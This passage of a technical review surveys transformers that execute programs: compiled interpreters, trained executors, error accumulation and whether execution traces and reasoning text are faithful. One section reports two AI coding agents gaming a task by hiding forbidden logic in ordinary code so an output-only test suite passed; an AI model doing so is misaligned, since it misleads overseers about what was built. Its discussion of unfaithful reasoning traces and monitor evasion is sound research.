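With the smaller host, the router recognised all 30 story requests in the test but also sent 4 of the 30 other messages to the generator. One asked for a haiku, one for a limerick, one for the history of the Eiffel Tower, and one about a story the user had already read. In the last two cases the user would get a made-up children's story instead of an answer, even though the circuit executed perfectly.

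Sah builds this decision into the weights. His circuits check the text for a supported arithmetic expression and add exactly zero to the host's scores if there is none. They added zero on all 10,534 test texts that they were not supposed to answer, including dates, computer code and decimal numbers. This is possible because the circuits accept only a narrow range of expressions. For instance, they ignore `888+-25=` because the tokenizer joins the plus and minus signs into one token. A request for a story has no such fixed form, so LM² has to leave the decision to the host.

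### Can compiled weights learn?

*The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary from about two weeks after Percepta's post, emphasizes that the whole process "remains differentiable". If this were true in a useful sense, gradients, which measure how small changes affect a result, could pass through a program's run and be used to train the model around it.

Hard-max lookups pass gradients to the stored value but not to the address. In the pointer example, adding 0.1 to the value in cell 7 adds 0.1 to the output. But changing the address from 4 to 4.1 changes nothing, so the gradient gives no indication that cell 5 would have been the right one. Gradients also don't reach jumps or the choice of instruction, where many programming errors occur.

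Softmax attention does provide a gradient for the address, but it disappears as the lookup becomes accurate. Suppose the machine reads cell 3, which contains 0, while cell 4 contains 200 and all other cells contain 0. With the parabolic keys from earlier and an inverse temperature β, the results are:

| β | Value read (should be 0) | Gradient with respect to the address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 83 |
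| 10 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.0000004 | 0.000016 |

At β = 1 the gradient is large, but the machine reads 41.5 instead of 0 and can't execute a program correctly. At β = 20, which is roughly what a long run requires, the gradient is almost zero. Even a large gradient might not be useful, because it only reflects the contents of neighbouring cells, and the right value might be as far away as cell 900.

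The steps between passes also impede gradients. Percepta's machine picks a token at the end of each pass, and a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which token it picks, so a gradient can get past this step only through the keys and values in the cache. Loom feeds its numbers directly into the next pass, but layer 8 rounds anything within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to that value, so small changes to those numbers disappear too.

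One can replace the missing slopes with those of a smooth function during training, as Brösamle did for exact-match attention. Chawla and Dhiman trained their story generator with the same kind of substitute before compiling it. The compiled version contains fixed integers, and they report no training afterward. Neither Turkcan nor Sah used training to produce their weights.

Further training could also damage a compiled circuit. If an update made the first coordinate of every parabolic key 0.1% too large, the score would peak at 1.001 times the requested address. Reads would still work up to address 499, but from 501 the head would fetch the next cell instead. An update that small would be unremarkable in a language model, where many weights contribute to each result.

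A safer option is to freeze the circuit and train the model around it. Earlier projects have done parts of this. Sah describes how Weng and colleagues (2024) connected compiled rule modules to language models through adapters trained by gradient descent. Turkcan mentions Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), who gave Llama 3 memory, registers and a library of differentiable compiled algorithms. These projects make it plausible that a model can learn when to use a compiled circuit. But no published experiment appears to have improved a model by training through a long program run on Percepta's interpreter or any other compiled processor described here.

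## Training a model to execute programs

A compiler calculates an interpreter's weights, so every step is correct as long as the numbers stay within the limits of their format. Training doesn't guarantee correct steps, so researchers have to test a trained network and count its errors. The number of errors they can tolerate depends on how long the programs run.

### How small errors add up

If a network executes each step correctly with probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest run that succeeds with probability s:

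H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps without an error | 10,000 steps without an error | Longest run with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | practically never | 69 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 37% | about 6,900 steps |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | about 690,000 steps |

To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model needs an error rate below about 7 in 10 million per step. For Percepta's hard Sudoku, which takes up to 5.4 million tokens, the same odds would require fewer than about 1.3 errors per 10 million tokens.

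The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. Real runs differ on all three counts. A wrong value does no harm if the program never reads it, and some models correct their mistakes. With greedy decoding, errors aren't random, because the same context always produces the same token. An accuracy of 99.99% then means that the network mishandles one in 10,000 of the situations in the test. A program runs perfectly if it never reaches one of these situations, but fails every time if its main loop contains one.

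### Learning an interpreter from random programs

MicroPy, the language that Xu and colleagues designed for their trained executor, has no built-in arithmetic. It works with objects that have attributes, and its programs represent a number as a linked list of bits. Each step either retrieves something from the context, such as a function's definition or a variable's value, or rewrites an expression into a simpler one. For example, to evaluate `foo(bar(obj1))`, where both functions return their argument x, the network replaces the call to `bar` with its body, "look up x". It then finds x among the current variables and replaces the lookup with `obj1`.

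There are only a few kinds of retrieval and rewriting, so the training data can cover all of them. Xu and colleagues generate random, meaningless programs, run them on an ordinary interpreter, and turn single steps into training examples. Random programs rarely reach some states, such as particular combinations of nested calls, so a second generator starts from the desired call stack, builds a program that produces it, and keeps only the step where that stack occurs. Training took about a week on eight graphics cards and used roughly 500 billion tokens.

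The 252 test programs were written by people and apply six algorithms to inputs of different sizes, so they are less varied than 252 unrelated programs would be. The algorithms copy bits, flip bits, add binary numbers, multiply them, and check or solve small logic puzzles in which two to four variables have to satisfy up to six conditions. The network predicted every token correctly in all 224,708 steps. The longest run took 7,552 steps, about 60 times the 128-step limit for training programs.

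The evaluation scored each step separately, always starting from the correct state. This would normally hide the effect of accumulating errors, but it makes no difference when the network makes no errors, because its own output would have led to the same states.

Xu and colleagues also describe two failures of versions trained on less varied data. In the first, the network had to merge two lists of attribute changes into one list of 52 changes, which was about 300 tokens long and longer than any such list in its training data. It got the first 107 tokens right and then wrote `obj182` instead of `obj47`. The remaining 200 or so tokens were correct. The output was well formed, and nothing in it indicated that the object was wrong.

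The second failure involved functions without arguments, which never occurred in that version's training data. In a run of 3,544 steps, the network got seven tokens wrong, all near calls to these functions, so at least 99.8% of the steps were correct but the program still failed. Adding the missing cases to the training data fixed both failures. The final network's perfect score therefore depends partly on its designers anticipating what the test programs would need.

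### A trained one-instruction machine

Giannou and colleagues built a looped machine whose only instruction, SUBLEQ, combines a subtraction with a conditional jump. They set its weights by hand, and one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, wanted to know whether training could find similar weights. A student of his had tried to train such weights for a couple of weeks without success. *Can You Train a Computer?* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes how he then gave the task to two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He allowed them to set weights by hand but told them not to program SUBLEQ's logic into the forward pass.

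Both agents first tried ordinary training, which failed, and then cheated. Codex kept a transformer but surrounded it with conventional code that fetched the operands in advance, rounded the results and applied the rule for jumps. This hybrid passed the test suite, which checked only the outputs. Claude Code used a non-standard form of attention and did the subtraction in plain Python. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, it said it wasn't and rebuilt the machine with standard layers. The rules allowed this version, but its weights were set by hand rather than learned through training.

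In a second round, Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code much more guidance. The agent had been using about 65,000 tokens, one for each possible value. He suggested splitting values into bytes, which reduced the vocabulary to 256, and he thinks this may be the most important reason the training worked. The resulting network has 4.9 million parameters and simulates a computer with 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. Like Loom, it outputs the entire next state instead of a trace.

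At each step, only two of the 33 positions in the state change. A network that copied its input unchanged would therefore be right at 94% of positions without learning anything about the instruction. To prevent this, the training loss weighted errors at the two changing positions 100 times as heavily as errors elsewhere. The trained network got the changing positions right every time. Almost all its errors came from miscopying one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same.

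The network was correct on all of about 3,700 single steps that weren't in its training data, and on more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers. The longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps. The training data included single steps from multiplication runs, but no complete runs of any of these programs.

An error rate of 0.5% per run is still high for a computer. If every run took 61 steps, that would be about one error in 12,000 steps, and a run of 10,000 steps would succeed less than half the time. If most runs were shorter, the error rate per step would be higher.

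Codex never reached the required 99% in the second round and again built SUBLEQ logic into its code. But its version was harder, with numbers up to about 8 million, and it received little guidance beyond encouragement, so Papailiopoulos draws no conclusion about which agent is better. Codex concluded that its network had almost solved jumps and the choice of which cell to write to, but got the values wrong when the numbers were large.

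### Longer programs and longer traces

Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, trained networks to write out entire traces, appending each step to the context. The programs are simple Python functions that change numbers only by adding or subtracting 1, test only whether two values are equal, and contain no nested loops. Each trace entry gives a line number and, if a variable changed, its new value. The networks have about 154 million parameters. Sun trained ten variants ten times each on programs of 5 to 40 lines and traces of 5 to 103 steps.

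The variants differ mainly in how attention uses token positions. RoPE, the most common method in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. ALiBi lowers the attention scores of distant tokens, NoPE uses no explicit position information, and NaPE uses ALiBi in half the heads and NoPE in the other half. Canon layers mix each token with the few before it. The table gives the percentage of traces that were correct at every step, averaged over the ten training runs.

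| Variant | Like the training data (90–103 steps) | 121–142 steps | 172–300 steps | Programs of 41–60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 40.8 |
| NoPE | 99.0 | 91.6 | 14.2 | 46.5 |
| ALiBi | 96.8 | 93.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 |
| NaPE | 98.3 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 57.4 |
| NoPE with Canon layers | 100.0 | 95.3 | 35.3 | 64.8 |

The collapse in the fourth column is too large to be explained by errors accumulating over longer traces. If we take the middle of each range as the typical length, the RoPE network's 92.6% accuracy implies an error rate of about 0.08% per step. At that rate, it would get 83% of the longest traces right. It actually gets 3.9% right, which implies an error rate of about 1.4% per step, 17 times as high. The network seems to get worse at single steps once the trace exceeds the lengths it saw in training, even though everything still fits in its 4,096-token context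 window.

NaPE avoids most of this decline. Sun doesn't explain why, but NaPE's mix of attention heads suits the task. Heads that give more weight to recent tokens help the model read the program's current state from the latest records, and heads that ignore distance help it read the instructions far back at the start of the context.

Longer programs remained a problem for all ten variants. Part of the difficulty was that a network that had never seen line 41 couldn't write its number, so Sun shifted the line numbers by a random amount in half the training examples. Without this, no variant traced any of the longer programs correctly. The results may underestimate what these networks could learn, because accuracy on longer programs improved much more slowly than on the other tests, and Sun stopped training after about 10 billion tokens, around a fiftieth of what the MicroPy network received.

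The MicroPy network uses RoPE, which did badly here, yet it executed runs far longer than any in its training data. This is probably because it was trained more and because each MicroPy step starts from an explicit copy of the current state, with finished work erased. No input in the MicroPy tests exceeded 2,197 tokens, however long the run, so the network only had to repeat a familiar kind of step many times. Sun's networks, by contrast, had to search a growing trace for each variable's latest value.

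### Ordinary language models as interpreters

Sinha and colleagues tested general language models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best of the smaller models tested, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to complete 15 turns without an error.

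The models also got worse from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even a wrong one, so a model could recover by doing the next addition properly. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. With more errors in the history, even these models made more new ones. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

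Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped the other models, which is another reason to give a trained executor the current state instead of its full history.

When Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. This may overstate how reliably it would execute a program, because a model can split a long sum into parts, whereas each step of most programs depends on the one before. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current models.

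A model could get simple sums right by following a language's rules or by relying on its familiarity with similar code. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing the rules. They gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, together with a formal definition of what each symbol does. One version swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and − adds. Another replaces operators and keywords with letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language. A preliminary multiple-choice test showed that most of the models could read the formal notation.

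The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. The short programs, written by people, typically have 19 lines and take 20 steps. A program generator produced the complex ones, which typically have 794 lines and take 190 steps.

| Model | Final state, short programs, normal rules | Final state, short programs, swapped operators | Final state, complex programs, normal rules | Final state, complex programs, swapped operators | Full trace, short programs, normal rules |
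|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 55 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 69 | 39 | 32 |

QwQ 32B scored 7% with swapped operators, evidently because it executed most programs by the usual meaning of the symbols and ignored the definition. It scored 86% with unfamiliar letters, because these had no usual meaning to interfere. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly on short programs, so the failure is not inherent in language models, and more recent ones may well do better on the complex programs too.

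The low scores for full traces are partly due to strict marking. A correct trace has to list every state and name every formal rule in the right order, so a model can reach the right final state and still fail by misnaming one rule. GPT-5-mini selected the right rules only 80% of the time even in a separate test where the state didn't change until the end.

Xu and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 steps. The model wrote its own MicroPy interpreter in Python, ran it, and got 72.6% of the steps exactly right. The errors came from differences between its interpreter and the real one. This tests how well the model can reconstruct a language from its source code, not how well it would execute MicroPy without tools.

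### Training general models on execution traces

Companies have also added execution traces to the training data of general models, hoping that models trained on what code does will write better code. The largest example is the Code World Model, which Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team describes in *CWM* (2025). Its training traces alternate between a line of Python and the local variables after that line runs, with an ellipsis for values that haven't changed. They leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing a file, so even an error-free trace doesn't record everything the program does. The team also used another language model to rewrite millions of traces in plain English.

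To measure the effect of traces, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting the outputs of short Python functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects (18.6% to 18.4%). Adding records of agents working on software then raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 22.1%.

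Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, extended trace training to 14 programming languages. They had a language model add commands to existing programs to print selected values and branches during a run. They ran each program three times and discarded about 75%, mostly because their traces were empty or differed between runs. This left 1.3 million programs with traces.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included these traces scored 12.1 out of 100 on a test of trace prediction, against 0.75 for a model trained on the same mixture without them. The score measures how many pairs of consecutive lines in the predicted trace match the real trace. Some of the gain may come from learning the trace format, since the test uses the same format as the training data. On the more familiar task of predicting a function's output, adding the traces raised accuracy only from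 38.5% to 40.8%, a far smaller gain than in Meta's experiment.

Gupta and colleagues' best model, trained on more data, scored only 15.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools, scored 30.8 and got 5.6% of traces completely right. The scores are low partly because Gupta and colleagues kept the tasks on which three other models had done worst. They are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would trace an ordinary program correctly.

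### Which kinds of generalisation have been shown

The best-supported result is that a trained network can execute new programs made up of operations it has learned. The MicroPy experiment shows this for six algorithms the network had never seen, and the SUBLEQ machine shows it on a smaller scale. Neither network had to learn a procedure for multiplication, because the program it executed already contained one.

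Networks can also continue for many more steps than they did in training, at least if each step starts from a compact copy of the state. But existing tests can't show that they would run for a million steps without an error. If a network makes no errors in n independent test steps, its true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. For MicroPy's 224,708 steps, this gives a limit of about one error in 75,000 steps. At that rate, a million-step run would contain about 13 errors, and a run of about 52,000 steps would have an even chance of success. The true error rate could be much lower, or even zero. Showing that it is low enough for an even chance at a million steps would require no errors in more than 4 million varied test steps. Xu and colleagues also trained the network only once, so it isn't clear how often the same method would produce an equally good one.

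There is much less evidence that networks can execute larger programs or handle larger states. All of Sun's variants got fewer than two-thirds of the traces right for programs of 41 to 60 lines. The MicroPy network can't handle a program whose definitions and current state exceed 4,096 tokens, and its fixed vocabulary limits how many different names a program can use. Codex's attempt suggests that large numbers are a separate problem for networks that do arithmetic in a single pass. MicroPy avoids this problem by working bit by bit, which takes many more steps.

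None of these experiments shows that a small trained executor can adopt new rules. The MicroPy and SUBLEQ networks store their language's rules in their weights, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether what their network learned would transfer to an established language. Adding an operation to MicroPy would require generating new examples, retraining the network and repeating all the tests, because retraining can change how it handles the old operations. General language models can read new rules from a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them well on short programs, but with swapped operators it got only 39% of complex programs right.

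## What the trace shows compared with a tool call

Tzamos presents transparency as something that in-model execution has and tool calls lack. Transparency covers at least three properties, and a run can have one without the others. First, the intermediate states may be recorded where someone can read them. Second, the next step may depend on those recorded states, so that changing the record would change the run. Third, a person may be able to understand the record well enough to explain the result. A log file of a million unlabelled numbers, for example, has only the first property.

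### What each route leaves behind

The table compares what a person can see, without extra logging, after an ordinary tool call and after a run on Percepta's machine.

| | Tool call to Python | Percepta's in-model execution |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Python source, in the model's output | WebAssembly instructions, in the token sequence |
| Inputs | values written into the code, but not data that the code reads from files or the network | in the prompt |
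| Intermediate states | only what the program prints | the result of each step, in order |
| Output | in the model's context | in the trace |
| What ran the program | an interpreter with public source code | a network of numeric weights and a special decoder |

Only the row for intermediate states clearly favours in-model execution. The program is visible on both routes, but the Python version is usually easier to read because it can have variable names such as `price` and `total`, while compiled WebAssembly has numbered variables and stack operations. A programmer can also read the source code of the Python interpreter. The computation graph behind Percepta's weights is readable too, but the weights themselves are tables of numbers.

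### Logging a tool call

The steps of a tool call are hidden only when nobody has recorded them, and they are easy to recover. Python's standard library has a debugger that can stop at a chosen line and print the variables, and a hook that can call a logging function before every line. The harness normally keeps the code the model wrote, so an investigator can run it again with logging on, even if nobody logged it the first time.

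Even a complete log records only what the machine did, which may differ from what the source code suggests. In the earlier example, `print(3+5)`, Python's compiler works out the sum before the program starts. A log of the run would show Python loading an 8 and printing it, with no addition. Compilers from C to WebAssembly make similar simplifications, so Percepta's trace can also lack steps that appear in the C code.

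A program that reads the clock, draws random numbers or queries a live website may behave differently when it is run again. Programs on Percepta's machine avoid this problem because they can read only what is in the token sequence. But an outside WebAssembly interpreter is just as repeatable if it gets the same program and inputs, and it can print the same record. The austegard.com rebuild relied on this when it compared its traces with those of a reference interpreter. An ordinary interpreter is also a much faster way to see the steps.

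Tzamos is right on the narrower point that the steps a program takes during a tool call never enter the model's context unless the harness logs them and inserts the log. If a Sudoku solver has a bug and returns a wrong grid, the model receives only that grid, not the steps that produced it. Returning the full log may not be practical. For the hard Sudoku, it would be up to 5.4 million tokens, more than most language models can take in, so a harness would have to select part of it, such as the last hundred lines or the lines where a certain variable changed.

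In-model execution automatically puts every step into the context of the network that runs the program. In Percepta's demonstration, this network is an interpreter with fixed weights, and it can use the trace only to continue the program. A general model that shared the context might detect that a solver was repeating the same steps and stop it. That would be an advantage over a tool call, but Percepta hasn't demonstrated it. If the general model and the executor are separate networks, the general model receives the trace only if the harness copies it over, as it would copy a log from Python.

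### Recomputing the hidden values

The printed tokens may be a small part of what happens in a transformer, since later steps also read unprinted results from the KV cache.

The best answer to this objection comes from Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, who write the decoding loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the token sequence after k steps, M is the network, and ⊕ means appending the token that M returns. Only the tokens have to carry over from one step to the next. The KV cache saves time, but the network could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

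An investigator with the program, the trace and the weights can recompute every hidden value of the run, because with the weights fixed, those values depend only on the tokens and their positions. A key in the first layer depends only on one token and its position. A key in the second layer depends on what the first layer computed at that token and the ones before it, and so on up to the last layer. The unprinted carry in 200 + 100, for example, reappears when the same tokens pass through the network again. The investigator doesn't have to repeat the run token by token, because the network can process many positions at once when all the tokens are known.

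The argument requires the same weights, deterministic arithmetic, and the complete token sequence, including a record of any deletions. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which could change the last digits of a hidden value even if every printed token stays the same. Random sampling is not a problem, because the trace records each sampled token.

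This result doesn't separate in-model execution from a tool call, because a Python program, its inputs and the interpreter are also enough to recompute every intermediate value of a run. The result also holds for any ordinary transformer, including chat models whose hidden values nobody can fully interpret. A compiled executor adds a known meaning for the recomputed numbers. If the compiler has put the carry in a certain coordinate, an investigator who finds a 1 there knows what it stands for. In a trained network, the investigator first has to find out what the coordinate does, and it may not have a single role.

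### A record that the machine has to use

A stronger argument for the trace is that the executor depends on it. A compiled executor like Percepta's has no long-term memory other than its trace, so what it has written determines what it does next. Deleting half of an ordinary log while a program is running would not affect the program.

The countdown program from earlier shows the difference. After the second entry, cell 7 holds 1, and one more subtraction ends the loop. Suppose someone stops the machine at this point, changes the record to "cell 7 = 5", and lets the network process the altered tokens before it continues. The machine now reads a 5 and subtracts five more times instead of once. Changing the cell's older value of 2 in the first entry would have no effect, because no later step reads it. (Changing only the text on the screen would have no effect either, since the attention heads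 read the cache.)

Some values travel through the cache without being printed, but the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent calculations can stay hidden there. A result from one layer can only be used in a higher layer, whether at the same token or a later one. In a seven-layer network, such a chain can pass through at most seven layers before it has to go through a printed token. A loop counter that changes a million times, with each value computed from the last, therefore can't stay hidden in the cache while the network prints something else.

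Recurrent layers, which some newer language models combine with attention, don't have this limit. They pass a state from each token to the next within the same layer, so a hidden chain can continue for as long as the text does. An investigator can still recompute the state from the tokens, but the printed tokens no longer have to contain the values the computation depends on.

Training can produce the same dependence if the designers leave the network no alternative. The MicroPy executor, for example, gets only the definitions and the current state at each step, so it has to continue from what it has written.

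### What the trace leaves out

Percepta's entries give an instruction's result but not its name or operands, and Brösamle's transformer completes an entire multiplication between one token and the next. A reader can reconstruct the missing details only by running part of the machine again, at least on paper.

Designers could add detail to Percepta's trace, but runs would take longer. If every entry also contained the operation and two 32-bit operands, it would need nine more tokens, for a total of 14 instead of five. At the same speed, a three-minute Sudoku run would take more than eight minutes. Logging more also slows an ordinary interpreter, but its user can choose the level of detail for each run, and can log one function closely while ignoring the rest. Percepta's machine uses the trace as its memory, so users can't remove detail without losing something the machine needs, and adding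 detail means changing the format and compiling new weights.

Turkcan's Loom keeps no history unless outside software saves its state after each pass, which would take little storage. In the default version, the 64 data cells hold 8 bits each and the program counter has 10 bits, so a snapshot of everything an ordinary program changes takes 522 bits, and a million snapshots take about 65 megabytes. Without snapshots, one can't work out what happened from the final state alone, because many different runs can end in the same state, but one can run the program again given the initial state and the weights.

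In LM², the story generator compiled into a larger model, each printed token identifies one of 64 characters and a position from 0 to 127, or 13 bits in total. That token represents over a million weight operations, compared with about six for a token from QwenPU's compiled processor. QwenPU therefore has far more places to record a step, but this doesn't make its run readable, because a token can advance the processor without containing any value a person would want to know.

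The same generator also has state that a reader of the text would miss. Chawla and Dhiman explain that each of its eight memories assigns recent text to one of 2,048 storage locations, and two different phrases can share a location. When they do, the newer phrase overwrites what the older one stored. If the memory looks up the older phrase again, it can return a character that followed a different phrase. The story does not show this overwriting, although someone with the weights and the text could recompute it.

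An execution trace doesn't show why the model chose the program. If a user asks for the average of 3 and 5 and the model writes a program that adds them, the trace will accurately record how the machine arrived at 8, but the mistake happened before the first instruction ran. A tool call has the same limitation. In both cases, the only explanation in the context is whatever the model wrote before the program.

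### Reading a million steps

The roughly 1.1 million instructions of the hard Sudoku run would fill more than 21,000 pages if printed one per line, with 50 lines per page. Reading them at five seconds per line would take 1,500 hours. The lines would contain bytes and changes in stack depth, but nothing to indicate which instructions were the solver trying a 7 in the top row.

People would search such a trace rather than read it from start to finish, as they do with the full log of an ordinary processor. Suppose the solver puts two 7s in the same row. An investigator would look for the last write to one of those squares, then for the condition that allowed it, and so on back to the first mistake. A complete trace is very good for this because the investigator doesn't have to guess in advance which values will matter. With Percepta's format, the investigator also needs two ordinary debugging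 tools, a program to reconstruct the addresses before the search and a table that links WebAssembly instructions to lines of the C source.

A much shorter record may be better for understanding the algorithm. A Python solver can print one line whenever it tries a number or takes one back. That output leaves out almost all of the machine's work, but a person can follow it. The programmer has to decide what to print, though, and can get it wrong. Adding detail makes the record more complete but harder to read, so it's odd to treat completeness and readability as the same quality.

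Levy and colleagues give a good example of visible values that explain little. The Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A function can compute each number from all the earlier ones and append it to a list. The function needs every number on the list to compute the next, but someone who doesn't know the formula can't work out from the list how the function got 42. Another function might add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. It would work equally well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

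A compiled executor avoids both problems. The program supplies the missing formula, and the compiler's documentation can specify how the machine represents each value. If a network learns to write its own intermediate steps, there may be no program to compare them with, and nobody has chosen what the tokens mean.

### Traces that models learn to write

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content of a learned trace matters. Transformers with about 380 million parameters were trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the network had to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues with the one that has the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Each line of the trace gives a cell's coordinates and both distances,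 and records whether the algorithm has added the cell to the list or finished with it.

Because A* has exact rules, a program can replay a trace and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or marking a cell as done when it was never on the list of cells to explore. This makes the trace easier to check than reasoning in English, where people often disagree about what a sentence implies.

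In the main experiment, some networks learned from 500,000 mazes with matching traces. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the trace of an unrelated one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each network found a working path, not necessarily the shortest.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Matching traces | Shuffled traces | Valid traces among correct answers, matching |
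|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| Corridors without loops | open caves | 0.0 | 11.7 | none correct |
| Randomly placed walls | same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | open caves | 62.1 | 95.4 | 85.2 |

A network trained on corridor mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of them. Networks that wrote traces solved far more, and the improvement was just as large when the traces had nothing to do with the maze. The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct answer in any of the tests. Their output looks like an orderly search followed by a correct path, but the search couldn't have found that path.

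The networks with matching traces did better on validity, and 97.7% is impressive for a test in which one bad step fails the whole trace. But in a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on problems like those in training to 51.8% on the longest ones, where the remaining correct answers followed a search that broke the rules somewhere.

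Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method used for many reasoning models. On the mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the corridor mazes, validity rose slightly, so GRPO doesn't always reduce it. A developer who looked only at the answers would have seen steady progress on both kinds of maze.

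It isn't clear why an irrelevant trace helps. Each extra token gives the network another forward pass, and the added computation may help regardless of what the token is. The maze is also still in the prompt, so the network can compute the path from it without using the trace. Consistency seems to matter too. In another experiment, accuracy dropped when only a small share of the training traces were shuffled, but recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, though they call this idea speculative.

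The results don't prove that the networks with matching traces ignored those traces. Testing this would require altering a trace halfway through and seeing whether the path changed, as in the countdown example. Valmeekam and colleagues argue only that intermediate tokens don't need to have a meaning that people can interpret, which leaves open that some do. The networks were also small and worked on a single kind of puzzle, although the group reports largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model.

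Trace length was also an unreliable sign of effort. For familiar corridor mazes, the network generated longer traces when A* needed more operations, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. For mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was 0.02. The network solved five of 100 trivial problems with no walls in the way, and it often kept generating text until it ran out of space. In a compiled executor, by contrast, a longer trace means the program ran for longer.

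### Written reasoning in language models

Language models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, which the model uses to continue, from reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean to a person. The model may need the tokens to reach the answer even if the text poorly describes how it got there.

Levy and colleagues review earlier experiments and describe two kinds of failure. Reasoning text can leave out something that influenced the answer, and a model can disregard details of what it has just written. In another study by members of the same team, human readers also failed to identify which parts of a reasoning text had caused which later parts. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text isn't a faithful explanation. That is a fair warning against relying on it, but the evidence doesn't show that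 the text never matches the computation. The studies they review date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

The way developers train reasoning models gives some reason to expect such failures. If training rewards only a correct final answer, nothing directly requires the earlier steps to be true, complete or even relevant. Levy and colleagues also describe a conflict between two purposes. The tokens have to carry what the model needs for its next step, while a reader wants them to describe what the model has been doing, and the best token for one may not be the best for the other.

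There are reasons to expect at least some connection. Language models learn from human writing in which later sentences follow from earlier ones, and Levy and colleagues say this may bias models towards using words in their ordinary sense. A private code would then be harder to learn than plain English. The number of layers is also limited, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform, an ordinary transformer has to write down something that the later steps can use. Levy and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) as an example of models leaving things out of their reasoning, but that study's title has a different emphasis: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

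Users may not see the tokens. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, points out that one developer's production models show only a summary of them. A summary may be easier to read, but it is another generated text about the reasoning, and the recomputation argument doesn't work without the original tokens.

An assistant with a built-in executor would record its reasoning about which program to write, and then the trace of the run, in the same context. The two would deserve different amounts of trust. If the assistant explained that it was adding 3 and 5 because the user wanted a total, the trace could confirm the addition but not the reason for it.

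## What can be checked at each step

An execution trace follows exact rules, so software can check each entry. A step check compares one entry with what the traced program and the earlier entries require. If a trace starts from the right initial state, passes this check at every entry and ends with a halt, it is a correct run of the program, whatever kind of machine produced it.

### A checking algorithm

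The checker goes through the trace in order. It keeps the instruction pointer, the stack depth, and a table with the latest recorded value of each stack position and memory cell. For each entry, it does the following:

1. It selects the instruction that the pointer indicates and confirms that the entry has the right form for that instruction.
2. It looks up the operands in its table. If the trace format records operands, it also confirms that each one equals the latest write to its address.
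3. It carries out the operation and compares the result with the recorded one.
4. It confirms that the pointer and the stack depth change as the instruction requires, and that an output or halt marker appears exactly when it should.
5. It copies the recorded result into its table, even if the result is wrong, and moves on.

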